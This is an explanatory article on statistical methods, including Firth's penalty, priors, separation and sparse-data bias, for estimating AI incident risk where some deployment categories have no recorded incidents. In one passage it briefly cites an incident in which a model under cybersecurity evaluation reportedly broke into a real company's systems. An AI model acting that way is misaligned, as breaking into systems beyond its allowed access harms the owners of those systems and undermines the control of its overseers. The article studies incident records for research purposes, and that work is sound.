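# Firth and Bayesian Priors for Estimating AI Incident Risk When Some Deployment Categories Have No Recorded Incidents

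## What AI incident records contain and what a category with no incidents means

AI incident risk estimation uses records of past harm to estimate how likely an AI system is to cause harm and which features of its use raise or lower that likelihood. Analysts usually consider the sector where the system is deployed, how far it acts without human approval, and who uses it. Dividing the records this way leaves few incidents in each category and none in some. For an empty category, ordinary regression gives an infinite effect, a failure that statisticians call separation. Firth's penalty, named after the statistician David Firth, corrects the estimation formula so that it gives a finite estimate. A Bayesian prior, which specifies before the analyst sees the data how plausible different effects are, also gives a finite estimate. How much trust that estimate deserves depends on why the category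 has no recorded incidents, and judging that takes some knowledge of the records.

### Three public collections

Human editors build the AI Incident Database, mostly from press coverage. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system had a part in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The editors do not judge whether an allegation is true. They group all reports of the same event under one incident number, so an event covered by forty newspapers counts once. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm, but it usually does not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. According to the database's *Large language model developers* page, incident numbers had reached at least 1836 by late November 2026. This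 only roughly indicates the database's size, because editors sometimes merge two records and retire a number.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is a much larger and rougher collection, with about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. Its software starts from clusters of news articles that Event Registry assembles from more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The total includes both incidents and hazards, which are situations that could plausibly lead to harm. One entry dated 1 December 2026 covers a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could trigger a collapse in asset prices. No AI system had harmed anyone, but the entry is labelled "financial and insurance services" and "real estate", so an analyst counting entries by industry would record an event for real estate.

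AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later became an open public resource. It describes its subject as incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation", which is broader than harm alone.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three collections, removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, and grouped duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor. The total is probably the most useful single count of recorded AI harm, and it is less than half the number of entries in the OECD monitor alone.

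### Sectors with one incident or none

Nine thousand incidents sounds like plenty for a regression. But somebody has to classify them first, and the classified incidents bunch up in a few categories. Annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, have sorted part of the AI Incident Database by sector. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give the results twice, once for all the classified incidents and once for those that also meet CSET's own definition of AI harm, which requires a direct link between the harm and the behaviour of an AI system. A selection of the rows:

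| Sector | All classified incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's harm definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Human health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Financial and insurance | 7 | 4 |
| Manufacturing | 3 | (blank) |
| Defense | 2 | 1 |
| Real estate | 2 | 1 |
| Other service activities | 1 | 1 |

The "all incidents" column totals only 268. Manufacturing falls from three incidents to zero between the columns because the annotators applied a narrower definition of the outcome, not because factories became safer.

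Some categories also have few incidents when records are classified by type of risk. The MIT AI Incident Tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's records by domain of risk. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents, including 567 under malicious actors and 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page shows no more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the 1,901 incidents they could match to company filings into 24 risk types, two of which had none.

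The number of empty cells grows when an analyst classifies incidents by more than one feature at once. CSET distinguishes three levels of autonomy: the system acts with no human watching, a human watches and can override it, or the system only makes suggestions and a human decides. Seventeen sectors and three levels make 51 cells for those 268 entries, and adding the type of user would make more.

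### Exposure and the incident rate

A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. It might be measured in deployments, conversations, device-years or miles driven. Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. For example, according to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A raw count of deaths would show a smaller improvement if people now fly more.

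Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people notice and report incidents, the amount of use, and the harm per unit of use, so a rising count could come from any of these. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, while the OECD describes incidents as a shrinking share of all AI news. Both can be true, but neither gives a rate per use, because the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

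### The regression terms, with small numbers

Suppose an analyst has a list of 550 deployments and knows which of them had an incident in the past year. The numbers are invented.

| Category | Deployments | Incidents | Risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (reference category) | 400 | 8 | 2% | 8/392 = 0.020 |
| Medical advice | 100 | 6 | 6% | 6/94 = 0.064 |
| Factory control | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0/50 = 0 |

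The odds are the number of deployments with an incident divided by the number without one. An odds ratio is a category's odds divided by the odds of the reference category, here customer service. For medical advice it is 0.064/0.020, or 3.13 when calculated from the unrounded odds. This is close to the ratio of the risks, which is 3, as is always the case when incidents are rare.

Logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a sum of effects. Writing p for the probability of an incident, the model here is

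log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × (medical advice) + b₂ × (factory control),

where each bracket equals 1 for deployments in that category and 0 otherwise. The intercept b₀ is the log odds for customer service, −3.89, and b₁ is the logarithm of 3.13, or 1.14. The method earns its keep when the analyst adds autonomy and type of user, because each coefficient then compares deployments that are alike on the other features. Software normally finds the coefficients by maximum likelihood: it picks the values under which the observed data are most probable. For factory control the odds ratio is 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so b₂ has no finite estimate.

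Poisson regression suits data in which each row is a count of incidents over some amount of use. It models the logarithm of the expected count as log(exposure) + b₀ + b₁ × (medical advice), plus terms for any other predictors. The log(exposure) term, called the offset, has a coefficient fixed at 1, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected count. If the eight customer-service incidents arose in 4 million conversations and the six medical ones in 1 million, the rates are 2 and 6 per million, and the rate ratio is 3. Without the offset, an analyst would compare only the counts and wrongly conclude that medical advice was safer.

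A prior is a probability distribution that the analyst assigns to an unknown quantity before looking at the data. The simplest kind acts like extra observations. If the analyst's prior for factory control is equivalent to one incident in 50 imaginary deployments, adding the 50 real deployments, which had no incidents, gives one in 100, or an estimated risk of 1%. A colleague who starts from one incident in 500 ends with one in 550, or about 0.2%. The two estimates differ more than fivefold even though the data are the same, and the only incident in either calculation comes from the prior. In a regression, the prior usually goes on the coefficient. For instance, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the log odds ratio puts 95% of its probability on odds ratios between about 0.14 and 7.1.

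### Three reasons for a zero

The most common innocent explanation for a zero is too little exposure. If factory control had the same 2% risk as customer service, the chance of seeing no incidents in 50 deployments would be 0.98^50, or 36%. At a true risk of 6%, the chance would still be between 4% and 5%. The zero is therefore very weak evidence that factory systems are safer than customer-service systems, though it is evidence against a risk well above 6%.

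As of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Suppose that it approves one, that 500 patients use it for a year, and that serious incidents occur once in 10,000 patient-years. The expected number of incidents that year is 0.05, and the probability of having none is 95%. If the incident rate were ten times as high, the probability of having none would still be 61%.

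Some events cannot happen in a category. A text-only chatbot cannot run over a cyclist, so an analyst who models vehicle collisions should leave text-only chatbots out of the data. Otherwise a penalty or a prior would assign them a small positive risk of something impossible. A database's rules can also keep a category nearly empty. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to presume that model errors fall outside the database when they stay inside testing and have no consequential use, so a category such as "systems in internal testing" will show few or no incidents almost regardless of how the systems behave. Each case still needs checking, because a test can produce a recorded incident. Incident 1627 in the AI Incident Database concerns a cybersecurity evaluation by Anthropic in which the model Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly broke into a real company's systems.

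The most troublesome zeros occur when incidents happened but nobody recorded them. In June 2021, police in Maryland allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead to arrest the wrong woman. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the arrest as Incident 1476, among the records that editors added to the database between May and July 2026. An analyst counting such arrests in the database would have missed it for nearly five years. The same batch contains at least fifteen incidents about manipulated media in Kosovo, six of them from 2025. Atherton explains that they were added because he searched local coverage of an election and then worked back through older reports.

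When the problem is too few deployments, more deployments bring the estimated risk closer to the truth. But when incidents go unrecorded, each additional deployment without a recorded incident lowers the estimate further and narrows the interval around it, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The CSET table does not show which explanation fits manufacturing or real estate. Those sectors may have few AI systems, or few that could hurt anyone. Atherton and McGregor also warn that harms inside private organisations are likely to be under-represented, which would apply to most factories.

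### The missing rows

In the invented example, 536 of the 550 deployments had no incident. A real incident database records only incidents, so in a table built from it alone, every outcome is "yes", every sector appears to have a risk of 100%, and a logistic regression has no variation in the outcome to explain. In the CSET table, information and communication has 41 times as many incidents as real estate. The two sectors are equally risky if it also has 41 times as many deployments, but real estate is roughly ten times as risky if it has 400 times as many. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

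The analyst can find the missing deployments. In slides for a US National Institute of Standards and Technology workshop, Carnegie Mellon University (2026) proposed linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems, which list each system's purpose and the parties responsible for it. Companies keep similar inventories of their own AI use. Linking the two kinds of record is difficult. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, found vendor names the least reliable link, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated applications, while a closely similar failure may involve a different model. They describe a method that compares machine-written summaries of each system's purpose. The method can use only what organisations agree to disclose, and they caution that a use case with no matching incident may still be risky.

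An analyst can estimate odds ratios without a complete list of deployments. Suppose the analyst keeps every deployment with an incident but can trace only a random half of the others, 196 in customer service and 47 in medical advice. The odds ratio is (6/47)/(8/196), which is 3.13 again. The absolute risks are too high (3.9% for customer service), but the analyst can correct them if the sampling fraction is known. The comparison becomes unreliable if the fraction differs between categories without the analyst's knowledge, as it would if hospitals published their inventories and factories did not.

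Where no list exists, an estimate of total use can serve as the offset in a Poisson regression. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of voice-cloning fraud, where census figures and survey data on scams yield an estimate of the exposed population. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. That seems right, since a hundredfold uncertainty about exposure creates a hundredfold uncertainty about the rate.

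### Asking about severity instead

The alternative is to model which recorded incidents were severe. In the MIT export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, each incident has severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. A regression of severity on sector or autonomy includes both severe and non-severe incidents, and it can describe patterns in the record, such as whether reported incidents in transport involve physical injury more often than those in finance.

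Such a regression cannot estimate how likely an incident is, and even the severity comparison is fragile. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public disclosures about AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools or in the physical world. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, the share with realised harm was 8% for both assistants and systems that need human approval, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this pattern does not identify an effect of autonomy. The catalogue mixes real-world failures and attacks, where 179 of 202 records involved realised harm, with vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated, where only 5 of 285 did. Only two of the records for systems that need human approval are real-world failures or attacks,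 compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems.

Differences in press coverage alone can create such a gap. Two sectors might each have 100 incidents, ten of them severe. Journalists might report every severe incident, but only half of the 90 mild ones in the first sector and a tenth in the second. The database would then hold 55 incidents from the first sector, 18% of them severe, and 19 from the second, 53% of them severe. The odds ratio for severity in the database would be 5, although the same share of incidents was severe in both sectors.

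An incident catalogue without denominators can still be used to find gaps in a test suite. Kumar and colleagues compared theirs with InjecAgent, a security test suite for agents. All 1,054 InjecAgent cases begin with an attacker, but the catalogue includes 92 safety failures in which no attacker took part, so the suite omits a kind of failure that people have already reported. The catalogue can't be used to assess severity in a sector with no recorded incidents, because it has no records for that sector. Some categories that do have records have very few, and none involving realised harm. The category for cases in which someone merely elicited an output from the system contains two records, neither with realised harm, and Kumar and colleagues declined to give a percentage for it.

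## Why ordinary regression fails, and what an inflated estimate is

An analyst who has found the deployments without incidents can fit a regression, but categories with no recorded incidents still cause a problem. The invented data below include two such categories. The analyst compares B with A in one regression and C with A in another.

| Category | Deployments | Incidents | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
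| A (reference category) | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| B | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |

If B had the same risk as A, we would expect 0.1 incidents in B, and the probability of seeing none would be about 0.90. If C had the same risk as A, we would expect 10 incidents in C, and the probability of seeing none would be about 0.00005. The absence of incidents is therefore strong evidence that C is safer than A, but it is unremarkable in B. Maximum likelihood nevertheless gives both categories the same effect, a log odds ratio of minus infinity.

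### A likelihood with no peak

Maximum likelihood estimation requires finding the best-fitting value of b, the empty category's log odds ratio. The intercept, estimated from A's data, is log(20/9,980), or −6.21. With the intercept fixed at that value, the probability of seeing no incidents in the empty category depends only on b.

| b | Odds ratio | Probability of no incidents in B | Probability of no incidents in C |
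|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.000045 |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.964 | 0.025 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.987 | 0.26 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.9993 | 0.93 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.999995 | 0.9995 |

Both probabilities rise at every step down the table. If a category has n deployments and no incidents, and the model gives each deployment a risk of p, the slope of the log-likelihood in b is −n × p. Because p is above zero for every finite b, a lower b always fits slightly better and the search never reaches a maximum. But B's likelihood rises by only about a tenth over the whole range, while C's rises more than 20,000-fold. That difference is the evidence about how safe each category is, and an analyst who reports only where the maximum is discards it.

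Albert and Anderson worked out the general condition for this failure in 1984, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2021) restates it. Here x is the list of a deployment's predictors, including a 1 for the intercept, and γ is a list of weights, one per predictor. The weighted sum γ·x gives each deployment a score.

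- Complete separation: some γ makes the score positive for every deployment with an incident and negative for every deployment without one.
- Quasi-complete separation: no γ does that, but some γ makes the score zero or positive for every deployment with an incident and zero or negative for every other deployment, without making all the scores zero.
- Overlap: no γ does either.

Albert and Anderson showed that at least one coefficient is infinite under either complete or quasi-complete separation, and that all coefficients are finite under overlap. In the comparison of B with A, a weight of −1 on B and 0 on the intercept gives every B deployment a score of −1 and every A deployment a score of 0. All the incidents are in A, so this is quasi-complete separation. This is the usual kind when incidents are rare, because nearly every category contains deployments without incidents. According to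 *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* in the manual for the statistics package SAS, the log-likelihood approaches zero under complete separation, meaning perfect prediction, and another constant under quasi-complete separation, which is −144.3 for A and B.

Separation can occur even when every category has incidents, so checking each category for a zero is not enough to find it. Suppose that every hospital deployment needs human approval, while some factory deployments need approval and others are autonomous. Incidents occur in hospitals and among the autonomous factory systems, but not among the factory systems that need approval. Both sectors and both levels of autonomy then have incidents. But a score that starts at −1 and adds 1 for a hospital and 1 for autonomy separates the data, because it is 0 wherever an incident occurred and −1 in the one combination without any. This time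 the estimates are too high, with infinite odds ratios for hospitals and for autonomy. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin, 2019) gives a small data set in which neither of two combinations of predictors appears to separate the data, but their average does. With many predictors, an analyst needs an algorithm to find such cases.

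Rare outcomes make these failures common. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (Chang, 2026) simulated data with three predictors and a 1% event rate. Ordinary logistic regression was unstable in 67% of samples of 100 and 9% of samples of 500, where "unstable" means that the sample contained only one of the two outcomes, the fit failed to converge, or the coefficients were extremely large. Chang then drew samples of 500 from a real American health insurance experiment in which 1.5% of people rated their health as poor. With six predictors, 30% of the fits were unstable. Adding the predictors' squares and pairwise products, for 27 terms in all, raised this to 100%. Adding sector-by-autonomy interactions to a model of AI incidents expands the model in much the same way.

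### What the software prints

When a coefficient is infinite, software usually prints the value it had reached when it stopped. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a model of team strength to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R's standard regression function gave the team a coefficient of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and issued no warning. A check for separation confirmed that the coefficient was actually minus infinity and its standard error was infinite.

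Where the search stops depends on the program. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* runs the same ten observations through old versions of four packages. For the predictor that causes the separation, SAS printed a coefficient of 6.97, SPSS 17.92 and R 19.18, while Stata dropped the predictor along with seven of the ten observations. The other predictor's coefficient was −0.12 in all four. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) attributes such disagreements to the programs' different stopping rules.

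The printed standard error does the most harm. A Wald interval, the default in most software, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the software calculates the standard error from how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the estimate. Towards minus infinity the curve is almost flat, so the standard error is enormous. If the search stopped at −15 for both constructed categories, the standard error would be about 5,700 for B and 570 for C, and the Wald p-values would be 0.998 and 0.98. An analyst would conclude that neither category differs detectably from A. A likelihood ratio test gives p-values of 0.65 for B and 0.00006 for C. The flatness doesn't affect this test because it compares the height of the likelihood at its limit with its height at no effect. The Wald test failed in the same way on the basketball data, where it found no apparent difference between a team with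 no wins in 17 games and one with 13 wins.

### The same failure with counts and exposure

Poisson regression fails in the same way. Correia and colleagues show that the estimate does not exist exactly when some weighted sum of the predictors is zero for every row with incidents, never positive for the rows without incidents, and negative for at least one of those rows. Unlike logistic regression, Poisson regression still gives a finite estimate for a category in which every deployment had an incident.

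*Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* (Joshi, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 1,161 coronavirus tests of Austrian workers without symptoms in March 2020. Three of 365 hospital workers, three of 444 nursing home workers and none of 352 supermarket workers tested positive. Supermarkets were the reference category, so both risk ratios were infinite. If hospitals had been the reference, the ratio for nursing homes would have been 0.82. An analyst of AI incidents should therefore choose a reference category with plenty of incidents, although the estimated effect for a category with no incidents stays infinite whatever the choice.

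Joshi and colleagues also note that whether an estimate exists depends only on the number of positive tests in each group, not on how many people were tested. A category with no incidents in a thousand conversations and one with none in a billion both get an estimate of minus infinity. An exact method, which uses the probabilities of all the ways the observed events could have been distributed among the groups, at least gave them an interval with a finite lower limit. For nursing homes compared with supermarkets, it ran from 0.46 to infinity, so the data did not rule out equal risk.

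Wald intervals can also be too narrow. In a study of 2,405 dental implant operations, no light smoker had a bleeding complication, and SAS reported a rate ratio of about 20 billion for heavy against light smokers. The Wald interval had shrunk to the estimate itself, which made the estimate look perfectly precise.

### What a zero does show

A simple upper limit on the risk accounts for exposure, which the infinite estimate does not reflect. If the risk is p and deployments are independent, the probability of no incidents in n deployments is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest risk consistent with zero incidents at that level. The limit is 5.8% for B and 0.06% for C.

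The rule of three approximates the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the limit is about 3/n. That gives 3/50, or 6%, for B and 3/5,000, or 0.06%, for C. A's observed risk is 0.2%, so B could be about 29 times as risky as A, while C has at most about three tenths of A's risk.

The limit accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If half the incidents in C went unrecorded, the limit on its true risk would be about twice as high. If all 5,000 deployments run the same model from one vendor, a single fault could affect them all, so they provide less information than 5,000 independent trials. Chang's warning that finite data never show a probability to be exactly zero applies to C as well as B.

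### Four meanings of "inflated"

People call an estimate inflated for at least four reasons, and a prior helps with some much more than others. In every case, "inflated" refers to the estimate's distance from no effect. For a category with no recorded incidents, an inflated estimate exaggerates how safe the category is.

Sometimes the estimate is infinite, as it is for B and C. A prior or penalty that makes very extreme effects improbable always gives a finite estimate, because at some point the penalty for lowering b further outweighs the tiny gain in fit. That estimate may still be far from the truth.

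A finite estimate can also be too extreme on average over repeated samples, which is called sparse-data bias. For example, suppose category B's true risk equals A's, so the true odds ratio is 1. In about 90% of samples, B has no incidents and the estimated odds ratio is 0. In about 9%, it has exactly one, and the estimate is (1/49)/(20/9,980), or 10.2. The remaining samples give 20 or more. Maximum likelihood can't return an estimate near 1, because that would require about 0.1 incidents in B, and incidents are counted in whole numbers.

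Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Sparse data bias*, treat it as a warning sign when estimates move further from no effect as the analyst adds variables. In one study of intensive care after joint replacement, the odds ratio for ever having smoked rose from 10.6 before adjustment to 65 after, with an interval from 6 to 672, even though the model's 120 events and 12 variables met the common rule of thumb of ten events per variable. They also recommend checking how much one record can change the result. In a study of fathers' radiation exposure and childhood leukaemia, moving a single child from exposed to unexposed cut the odds ratio from 57 to 19. Many incident records could be moved in the same way, because someone has to decide which sector or level of autonomy each report belongs to.

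Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets*, measured the bias by simulation. With 100 participants, about five events, four predictors and 5% of participants exposed, maximum likelihood gave an average odds ratio of 3.91 when the true value was 1, and 7.38 when it was 4. In a scenario modelled on a study with 17 deaths among 2,992 births, the average was 26 when the true value was 1. These averages leave out the data sets in which maximum likelihood gave no usable estimate. Leaving them out probably accounts for a good part of the excess, for the same reason that B's odds ratio is at least 10 whenever it isn't 0. The bias depended on the number of events and on how unbalanced the exposure was, and hardly at all on the total sample size, which ranged from 100 to 3,000, so ten thousand incident-free deployments in other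 categories do little to reduce the bias in an estimate for a category with one incident.

A prior can reduce sparse-data bias if the true effects mostly lie where the prior puts its weight. If a category is a hundred times safer than the reference category, a prior centred on no effect pulls the estimate away from the true value.

Selective reporting exaggerates effects even if the estimation method is sound. Suppose an analyst examines many categories of 50 deployments, each with three times A's risk, and reports only those significantly riskier than A at the 5% level. A category needs at least two incidents to reach significance. About 4% of the categories would have that many, and each of those would have an estimated odds ratio of at least 20, although the true odds ratio is about 3. Burstyn and colleagues call this effect size magnification and note that it adds to sparse-data bias.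 A prior helps somewhat by shrinking the extreme estimates that are reported, but it is better to report every category examined, whether or not the result is significant.

Confounding is a different problem, because the estimate may describe the data correctly and still mislead about the cause. Suppose every deployment in C requires human approval and few in A do. C's low risk may then come from the approval step. If so, a company that moved into C's sector without that step would get no protection. More data would make the misleading comparison more precise. A prior on C's coefficient does not help either, because the coefficient combines the effects of sector and approval, and the prior does not separate them.

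The usual defence against confounding is to add the confounder to the model, which makes the data sparser. Greenland and colleagues warn that the resulting sparse-data bias can exceed the confounding it removes. They cite a study of the appetite suppressant phenylpropanolamine and stroke. Its users probably had a higher risk of stroke to begin with, so adjustment should have lowered the odds ratio, but it rose from 11.9 to 15.9. A prior helps indirectly, by letting the analyst keep a confounder that maximum likelihood could not handle. In the AI deployment example, even that would fail if C and human approval coincided perfectly, because no deployment would have one without the other.

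### Waiting for more data

One possible solution is to collect data until the category is no longer empty. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019) tested this in *Bring More Data!* using 72 simulated settings, with 1,000 data sets in each. The data sets started with 80, 200 or 500 observations and had 2, 5 or 10 predictors. The outcome occurred in 10% or 25% of cases, and the true odds ratio of interest was 1, 1.4, 4 or 16. Whenever a data set showed separation, they added observations from the same population until the separation disappeared, and then used maximum likelihood. For comparison, they applied Firth's penalty to the original data.

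In most settings the two approaches had similar mean squared errors, but topping up increased the average sample to as much as 11.8 times its original size, and one data set needed 6,424 extra observations. After accounting for the extra observations, Firth's penalty on the original data was more efficient in all but four settings, where the two approaches were nearly tied. Neither approach worked well for samples of 80 with ten predictors and a 10% event rate.

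Stopping data collection as soon as separation disappears also biases the result. In an empty category, the last observation added is always an event, so the added data exaggerate the category's risk. Šinkovec and colleagues show this with a study of four bowel preparations for colonoscopy. At first the examination succeeded for all 239 patients given one of the preparations. After the study had grown from 4,132 patients to 5,000, there was one failure among 267, and maximum likelihood gave a log odds ratio of 1.4 in favour of that preparation. In the added patients alone, Firth's penalty gave an estimate of −0.84, in the opposite direction. The bias from stopping at a failure partly cancels the usual bias away from no effect, so estimates from the enlarged samples were often acceptable in the simulations.

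Incidents in AI deployments are usually much rarer than 10%. If B has the same risk as A, its first incident will take another 500 deployments on average, ten times as many as it has now. If B's risk is a tenth of A's, it will take 5,000. Waiting is still useful if the analyst decides in advance how long to wait, because each further deployment without an incident lowers the upper limit on B's risk.

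Any search of old news reports for missed incidents should cover every deployment category with the same effort. Searching only the empty category and stopping once an incident is found is worse than waiting, because it adds an incident without adding deployments and examines that category more thoroughly than the others.

### Dropping or merging the category

An analyst who "drops the category" may exclude both its deployments and its coefficient, or may delete only the coefficient and keep the deployments in the data.

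Correia and colleagues recommend dropping an empty category's deployments in logistic and Poisson regression. As the category's coefficient approaches minus infinity, the influence of its deployments on the other coefficients shrinks to zero, so dropping them leaves every finite maximum likelihood estimate unchanged. This result does not hold for gamma regression, which an analyst might use for the cost of incidents. If the analyst keeps the deployments, the software may reach nearly the same answer, but Correia and colleagues caution that it may also fail to converge or return wrong values.

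An analyst who deletes only the coefficient merges the empty category into the reference category without telling the reader. For B this hardly matters, since the reference risk changes from 0.200% to 0.199%. Merging C lowers the reference risk to 20/15,000, or 0.13%, so any other category with exactly A's risk appears to have 1.5 times the reference odds of an incident. Deleting a whole predictor, such as autonomy, because one of its levels is empty can remove a confounder and so distort the estimates for every sector.

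An analyst who sets a category aside, even properly, can draw conclusions only about the other categories. Some studies of AI systems have left out categories with no recorded incidents. Leaving out B loses little information, because 50 deployments without an incident are weak evidence, but leaving out C removes the best evidence in the table that some deployments are safer than others. The analyst should still report the number of deployments and the upper limit for any category set aside.

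Merging B with another category keeps its deployments in the data, but the estimate then depends on which category the analyst chooses. If B is merged with A, its estimated risk is 0.2%. If it is merged with a fourth category that has five incidents in 500 deployments, the estimate is 0.9%. Merging B with C gives a category that still has no incidents, but its upper limit is 0.06%, compared with 5.8% for B alone. B's own 50 deployments barely affect any of these figures. UCLA advises merging categories only where it makes substantive sense. For AI deployments, that would mean merging systems that could fail in the same way and do similar damage. The analyst should choose which categories to merge before looking at the incident counts. Even then, merging assumes that the two risks are exactly equal, which is a stronger assumption than most priors make.

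## Firth's penalty and how it can reverse an effect

An analyst who keeps B and C as separate categories needs a finite estimate for each. Firth's penalty is appealing largely because it provides one without any settings to choose. For C it gives a sensible odds ratio of about 0.05 relative to A, the reference category. For B the odds ratio is about 4.8, so fifty deployments without an incident look nearly five times as dangerous as A. The explanation starts with the penalty's original purpose, which was to reduce bias in maximum likelihood estimates rather than to handle separation.

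### The bias that Firth corrected

Suppose we expect 10 incidents in a category. The actual count varies around 10, and the estimated log odds depends on the logarithm of that count. A count of 8 lowers the logarithm by 0.22, but a count of 12 raises it by only 0.18. The estimated log odds is therefore too low on average, by about 1/(2μ) if the expected number of incidents is μ. Here that is 0.05, so the odds look about 5% too low.

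The bias of a maximum likelihood estimate is generally a series of terms, with one proportional to 1/n, a smaller one proportional to 1/n², and so on. Firth (1993), in *Bias reduction of maximum likelihood estimates*, showed how to remove the 1/n term by changing the equations that the estimate has to solve, so the analyst never needs the maximum likelihood estimate itself. This matters under separation, because subtracting a bias from an infinite estimate can't correct it.

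In the example, the correction amounts to adding half an incident to the count. The logarithm of y + ½ is larger than the logarithm of y by about 1/(2y), which cancels the shortfall. But the approximation works only when the expected count is reasonably large. At A's rate, we would expect 0.1 incidents in B, so 1/(2μ) is 5, which is too large for the approximation to hold.

Rainey and McCaskey (2021), in *Estimating logit models with small samples*, recommend the method to political scientists who work with small samples.

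### The penalised likelihood

Write ℓ(β) for the log-likelihood of a list of coefficients β. Firth's method for logistic regression maximises

ℓ*(β) = ℓ(β) + ½ log |I(β)|,

where I(β) is the Fisher information matrix and the vertical bars denote its determinant. The matrix measures how precisely data of this kind can determine the coefficients. Each deployment contributes in proportion to π(1 − π), where π is its modelled risk, so the contribution is largest at a risk of 50% and disappears as the risk approaches 0 or 1. The square root of the determinant is the Jeffreys prior, which explains why the same method has both a frequentist and a Bayesian description.

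Maximum likelihood solves one equation, called a score equation, for each coefficient. Firth's method solves a modified version:

Σ [yᵢ − πᵢ + hᵢ(½ − πᵢ)] xᵢᵣ = 0.

The sum runs over the deployments. yᵢ is 1 if deployment i had an incident and 0 otherwise, and xᵢᵣ is that deployment's value on predictor r. Firth's penalty adds the term hᵢ(½ − πᵢ). The leverage hᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much deployment i influences its own fitted risk.

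*Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) explains the modified equations as ordinary maximum likelihood on a larger data set. Every deployment gets two imaginary copies with the same sector, autonomy and type of user. One copy has an incident and the other does not, and each has weight hᵢ/2. Because the leverages depend on the fitted risks, the software must alternate between fitting the model and updating the weights.

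The leverages always add up to the number of coefficients, including the intercept, and the penalty adds half that many imaginary incidents. A model with CSET's 17 sectors and three levels of autonomy has 19 coefficients, so the penalty adds 9.5 incidents. If the model has a separate effect for each of the 51 combinations of sector and autonomy level, the penalty adds 25.5.

*An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* (Geroldinger, Blagus and colleagues, 2022) points out that recoding the predictors does not change a model fitted with Firth's penalty, a convenient property that many other penalties lack. For example, every estimated risk stays the same if the analyst makes B the reference category instead of A.

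### Why the estimates are always finite

Heinze and Schemper (2002), in *A solution to the problem of separation in logistic regression*, applied Firth's bias correction to separated data and called the procedure "an ideal solution to separation". They found that the estimates stayed finite in extensive numerical studies and conjectured, without proof, that this would hold for every data set. Firth had given only an intuitive argument in 1993, as *Existence of Firth's modified estimates in binomial regression models* (2023) notes.

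Kosmidis and Firth proved that the penalized likelihood reaches its maximum at finite coefficients. When any coefficient goes to plus or minus infinity, the determinant of the information matrix falls to zero, so its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The log-likelihood of yes-or-no outcomes can never exceed zero, so no improvement in fit can make up for the penalty.

The proof requires that no predictor is an exact combination of the others, so Firth's method can't separate the effect of C from the effect of human approval if the two coincide perfectly.

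*Adressing Separation* (2026) extends the method to joint models of a repeated measurement and the time to an event, and applies it to dropout from vocational training.

### Half an incident in every category

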